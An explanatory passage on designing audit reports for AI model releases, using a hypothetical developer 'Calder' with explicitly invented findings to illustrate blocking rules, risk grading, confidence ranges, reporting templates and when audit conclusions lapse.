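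The blocking rule would also sometimes delay a model that has no serious problem, because false alarms add up across five fields. Calder could require a second team to confirm every critical finding, but if each team independently catches 80% of real problems, both would catch only 64%. It would be safer to keep the block in place while the second team checks, and lift it only if that team finds a specific mistake in the first team's work.

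People will also argue about what counts as "critical", because much depends on it, so the auditors should define the word before testing starts. If a grade changes after Calder has read the draft, the report should give the old grade and the reason for the change.

The blocking rule is a better basis for a release decision than an average. The average could still help Calder's board follow general progress, as long as nobody uses it to approve a model.

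### Severity, likelihood and confidence

Even a grade for a single field can mix up severity (how bad the harm would be), likelihood (the chance that it happens within a stated period) and confidence (how much the auditors trust their own estimates). Suppose Calder's biology team and child-safety team both report a "medium" risk. The biology team may mean a small chance of thousands of deaths, based on a few weeks of tests. The child-safety team may mean almost certain harm to a few children, based on thousands of conversations. Calder should test the first risk further and fix the second.

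Executives can also mistake a low failure rate for a low likelihood of harm. If the model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 50,000 long conversations with minors, and has a million such conversations a year, Calder should expect about 20 dangerous answers annually. The auditors therefore need to know how many people will use the model and for what. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it also matters who gets access to a model.

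Many companies rate risks on a coloured grid of severity and likelihood, which can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a grid labels any probability below 10% "unlikely" and any loss between $10 million and $100 million "moderate". A 9% chance of losing $95 million would get a lower rating than an 11% chance of losing $12 million, although its expected loss is much larger ($8.6 million compared with $1.3 million).

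The report should give confidence as a range wherever possible. "About 1%, but we can't rule out 15%" is a reason to test more before release, whereas "about 1%, and almost certainly below 2%" may be a reason to go ahead. The ranges may have to be wide. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing whole systems or groups of AI agents introduces many more sources of variation than testing a single model.

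### What readers take from reports

Since 2013, financial auditors of many companies listed in London have had to give readers more than a standard opinion. They must also describe the main risks of error in the accounts and how they dealt with those risks. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) found that the change had no significant effect on how investors reacted to the reports, on audit fees or on audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) suggest that this is because investors already knew about most of the risks from other company documents.

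Experiments have found stronger effects on individual readers. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) gave business school graduates information about a company with a difficult accounting estimate. Those who read about the difficulty in a paragraph from the auditor were more likely to stop considering the company as an investment than those who read about it in management's notes. The effect was weaker when the auditor also explained how it had resolved the matter. In an eye-tracking study, Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) found that readers went more quickly to the parts of the accounts the auditor had highlighted, but paid less attention to the rest.

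These results only partly apply to AI. The London studies measured share prices, which reflect what thousands of investors know from many sources. Calder's board may know nothing about its biology risks except what the auditors write, so a longer report could be much more useful to it. The findings about attention are more likely to apply, because they concern how people read. If the auditors highlight three problems on the first page, they should expect the board to read less about the others. A sentence such as "Calder has since changed the password" may also calm readers more than it should. None of these studies tested executives deciding whether to release an AI model.

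In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Several specialist auditors could easily agree to call a risk "unlikely" and also have different odds in mind.

Defining the words in an appendix doesn't fully solve this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from its reports in 24 countries and found that people tended to read such words as closer to 50% than the scale specifies. Their interpretations were closer to the scale when the number appeared beside the word. Calder's auditors can do the same by writing "unlikely (10–30% within a year)".

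Numbers can also make the auditors seem to know more than they do. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that rounding forecasts of political events into a few broad categories made them less accurate, so precise numbers can contain real information. But those forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right, and nobody has that feedback about AI-assisted biological attacks. The auditors should therefore label each number as measured or judged, and give wide ranges for the judged ones.

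### Reports and templates already in use

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is one of the closest things to an audit report on several developers. It covers how four of them used and monitored AI in February and March. An executive at one of the four could use it to compare the company's monitoring with what others do, and might decide to restrict internal AI use or pay for better monitoring. METR's private report to each company would be the better guide to which weakness to fix first.

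The same executive could not use the review to decide whether to release a new model to the public. A review of internal use doesn't show whether children can use the product safely, and this one was not mainly about theft. Its findings were also about two months old when it was published. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If abilities in general grew at that rate, models could complete tasks about a third longer by the time the review came out.

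Biology has a published template for reporting test results. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) because reports on chemical and biological tests often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the work. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, with model examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate STREAM. The paper notes that some developers share many details with government institutes, so a gap in a public report doesn't mean nobody outside the company has seen the evidence.

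If Calder's biology team met all 28 STREAM criteria, the chief executive could be fairly sure that an outside expert had enough detail to check the tests, but would not know whether to release the model. A report could get a perfect score by describing the tests properly, even if the model gave excellent advice on making a weapon. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), not laboratory trials with novices like the one by Hong and colleagues.

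*Audit Cards* (2025) draws on a survey of 28 earlier works to propose a broader template with six kinds of context: who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, their access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It also asks auditors to justify their choices and state their limitations and assumptions. A company can add this information to an existing report instead of publishing a separate card. The template would suit all of Calder's specialists because none of the six kinds of context depends on the field.

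Government bodies are also working on common rules. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes principles for developers, outside evaluators, governments and academics. The principles are meant to let readers compare results from these groups, while allowing for differences in their interests and in what they disclose.

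Calder could use the STREAM template for the biology benchmarks and an audit card for every field. It would still need to add a page explaining which decision the results support.

### A one-page summary for Calder

The following summary uses invented findings. The lead auditor would send it to Calder's chief executive and board in June, a week before they decide on the release.

| Item | Summary |
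|---|---|
| Recommendation | Delay the release. Limit access to the weights to ten named employees from today. |
| Main reason | Testers copied the weights with a contractor's account. Release would put more copies on more servers. A delay alone would not stop a thief. |
| Refused access | Calder withheld the logs of its internal AI agents for 9–20 March, citing trade secrets. An arbitrator will rule on 15 June. |
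| Disagreement | One biology laboratory found that the unfiltered model gives serious help. A second found modest help. The first gave its volunteers three weeks and the second gave them four days. |
| Calder's response | Calder accepts the theft finding. It disputes the self-harm finding because few minors have long conversations. The auditors agree that few do, but keep the finding because the harm is serious. |
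| These conclusions lapse if | Calder changes the model version, filters, tools, age settings or access to the weights, or on 30 November at the latest. |

| Claim | Opinion | Severity | Likelihood within a year | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious help with cyberattacks | Clean: no success in 40 attempts on a defended network | High | Unlikely (2–10%) | Moderate |
| No serious help with biological weapons | Qualified: true only while the filters work and the weights are secure | Very high | Very unlikely (below 1%) if both hold | Low |
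| Thieves cannot steal the model | Adverse, critical | Very high | Unlikely (10–30%), but far too high | High |
| Minors can use it safely: conversations | Qualified: except long ones about self-harm | High | Almost certain (5–40 dangerous answers) | Moderate |
| Minors can use it safely: illegal images | No opinion: no legal authorisation to test | High | Unknown | None |
| Unintended behaviour (Calder's policy) | Qualified: no logs for 9–20 March | Moderate | Unlikely (5–20%) | Low |

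| Action | Owner | Deadline | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close contractor accounts and move the weights to a separate network | Head of security | 26 June | Security auditor, by a new break-in attempt |
| End long conversations about self-harm with a referral to a person | Head of product | 3 July | Child-safety auditor |
| Turn off image generation for all users until a lawful test is possible | Head of product | Before release | Lead auditor |
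| Hand over the March logs if the arbitrator orders it | General counsel | 17 June | Lead auditor |

The opinions don't all support the same decision. On its own, the self-harm finding would justify a release with conditions, and the clean opinion on cyberattacks would justify a release. The theft finding determines the decision because it is critical, and good results in other areas can't offset it.

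A clean opinion still leaves some doubt. After 40 attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 7%. The auditors can give a clean opinion if the highest acceptable rate they set beforehand was, say, 10%, but not if it was 1%.

The disagreement between the laboratories also affects how urgent the theft problem is. A thief would get a tool that seriously helps with biological weapons if the first laboratory is right, but mostly valuable commercial property if the second is. Calder can close the contractor accounts before settling this, but it needs an answer before it decides how much to spend on keeping out foreign intelligence services. A third laboratory could run a longer trial during the delay.

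The summary leaves out the biology questions, the prompts that produced bad answers about self-harm, and the finer details of the break-in, such as which server the testers reached. Every row should cite the section of the full report that contains the evidence, so that a sceptical director can check it.

### When a conclusion lapses

Brundage and colleagues compare their approach to existing rules in information security and aviation. A company with a security certificate has to keep its controls working between inspections, and an aviation company has to apply for a change to its certificate if it no longer meets the original requirements. Likewise, if a validity condition changed, an AI audit's conclusions would be flagged or downgraded, and developers would tell auditors about changes in advance.

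AISI has listed changes that call for new tests, including connecting a model to web search or other software, adapting it to a specific field, letting it handle longer inputs, and letting customers fine-tune it. Some relevant changes happen outside the company, such as when researchers publish a better way to build agents or a new method of getting past safeguards. Calder's conclusion could then be outdated even if the company hasn't changed the model, so Calder should name someone to watch for these developments.

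A change rarely affects every conclusion equally. Calder's contract could match changes to claims in advance:

| Change | Conclusions affected | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All | They end, and the auditors test the most dangerous abilities first |
| Weaker filter | Biology, minors | They are on hold until the teams have retested the filter |
| New web browser or other tool | Cyberattacks, unintended behaviour | They are on hold until the teams have tested the model with the tool |
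| Fine-tuning by customers | Cyberattacks, biology, minors | They are on hold until the teams know whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards |
| More people with access to the weights | Theft, and biology with it | They are on hold until the security auditor has checked the new accounts |
| New public method of bypassing safeguards | Biology, minors | The teams try the method within five days |

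A lapsed conclusion means that nobody has checked the current version of the model, not that the model has become dangerous. An executive should treat it like a claim with no opinion. Calder could undo the change, turn off the affected feature, or accept the risk for a few days while the auditors work. If it keeps the feature on, someone senior should sign for that decision.

The conclusions also need an end date, because some relevant changes will go unrecorded. If there is a 3% chance of an unrecorded change each week, the chance of at least one is about 31% after 12 weeks and 55% after 26 weeks. Six months is therefore a long limit for a fast-changing product. Calder's auditors might choose three months for the filters and a year for how the board makes decisions.

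Small changes are the hardest to deal with, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to them. There is no agreed threshold for when a change matters, so Calder could rerun a short automatic test for each field after every update and call in the auditors only if a result moved by more than a set amount. The test should compare the new version with the one the auditors examined, since a series of small changes could otherwise add up to a large one without setting off an alarm. The threshold should also take false alarms into account. With 40 updates a month and five tests per update, a 1% false alarm rate per test would produce about two false alarms a month.
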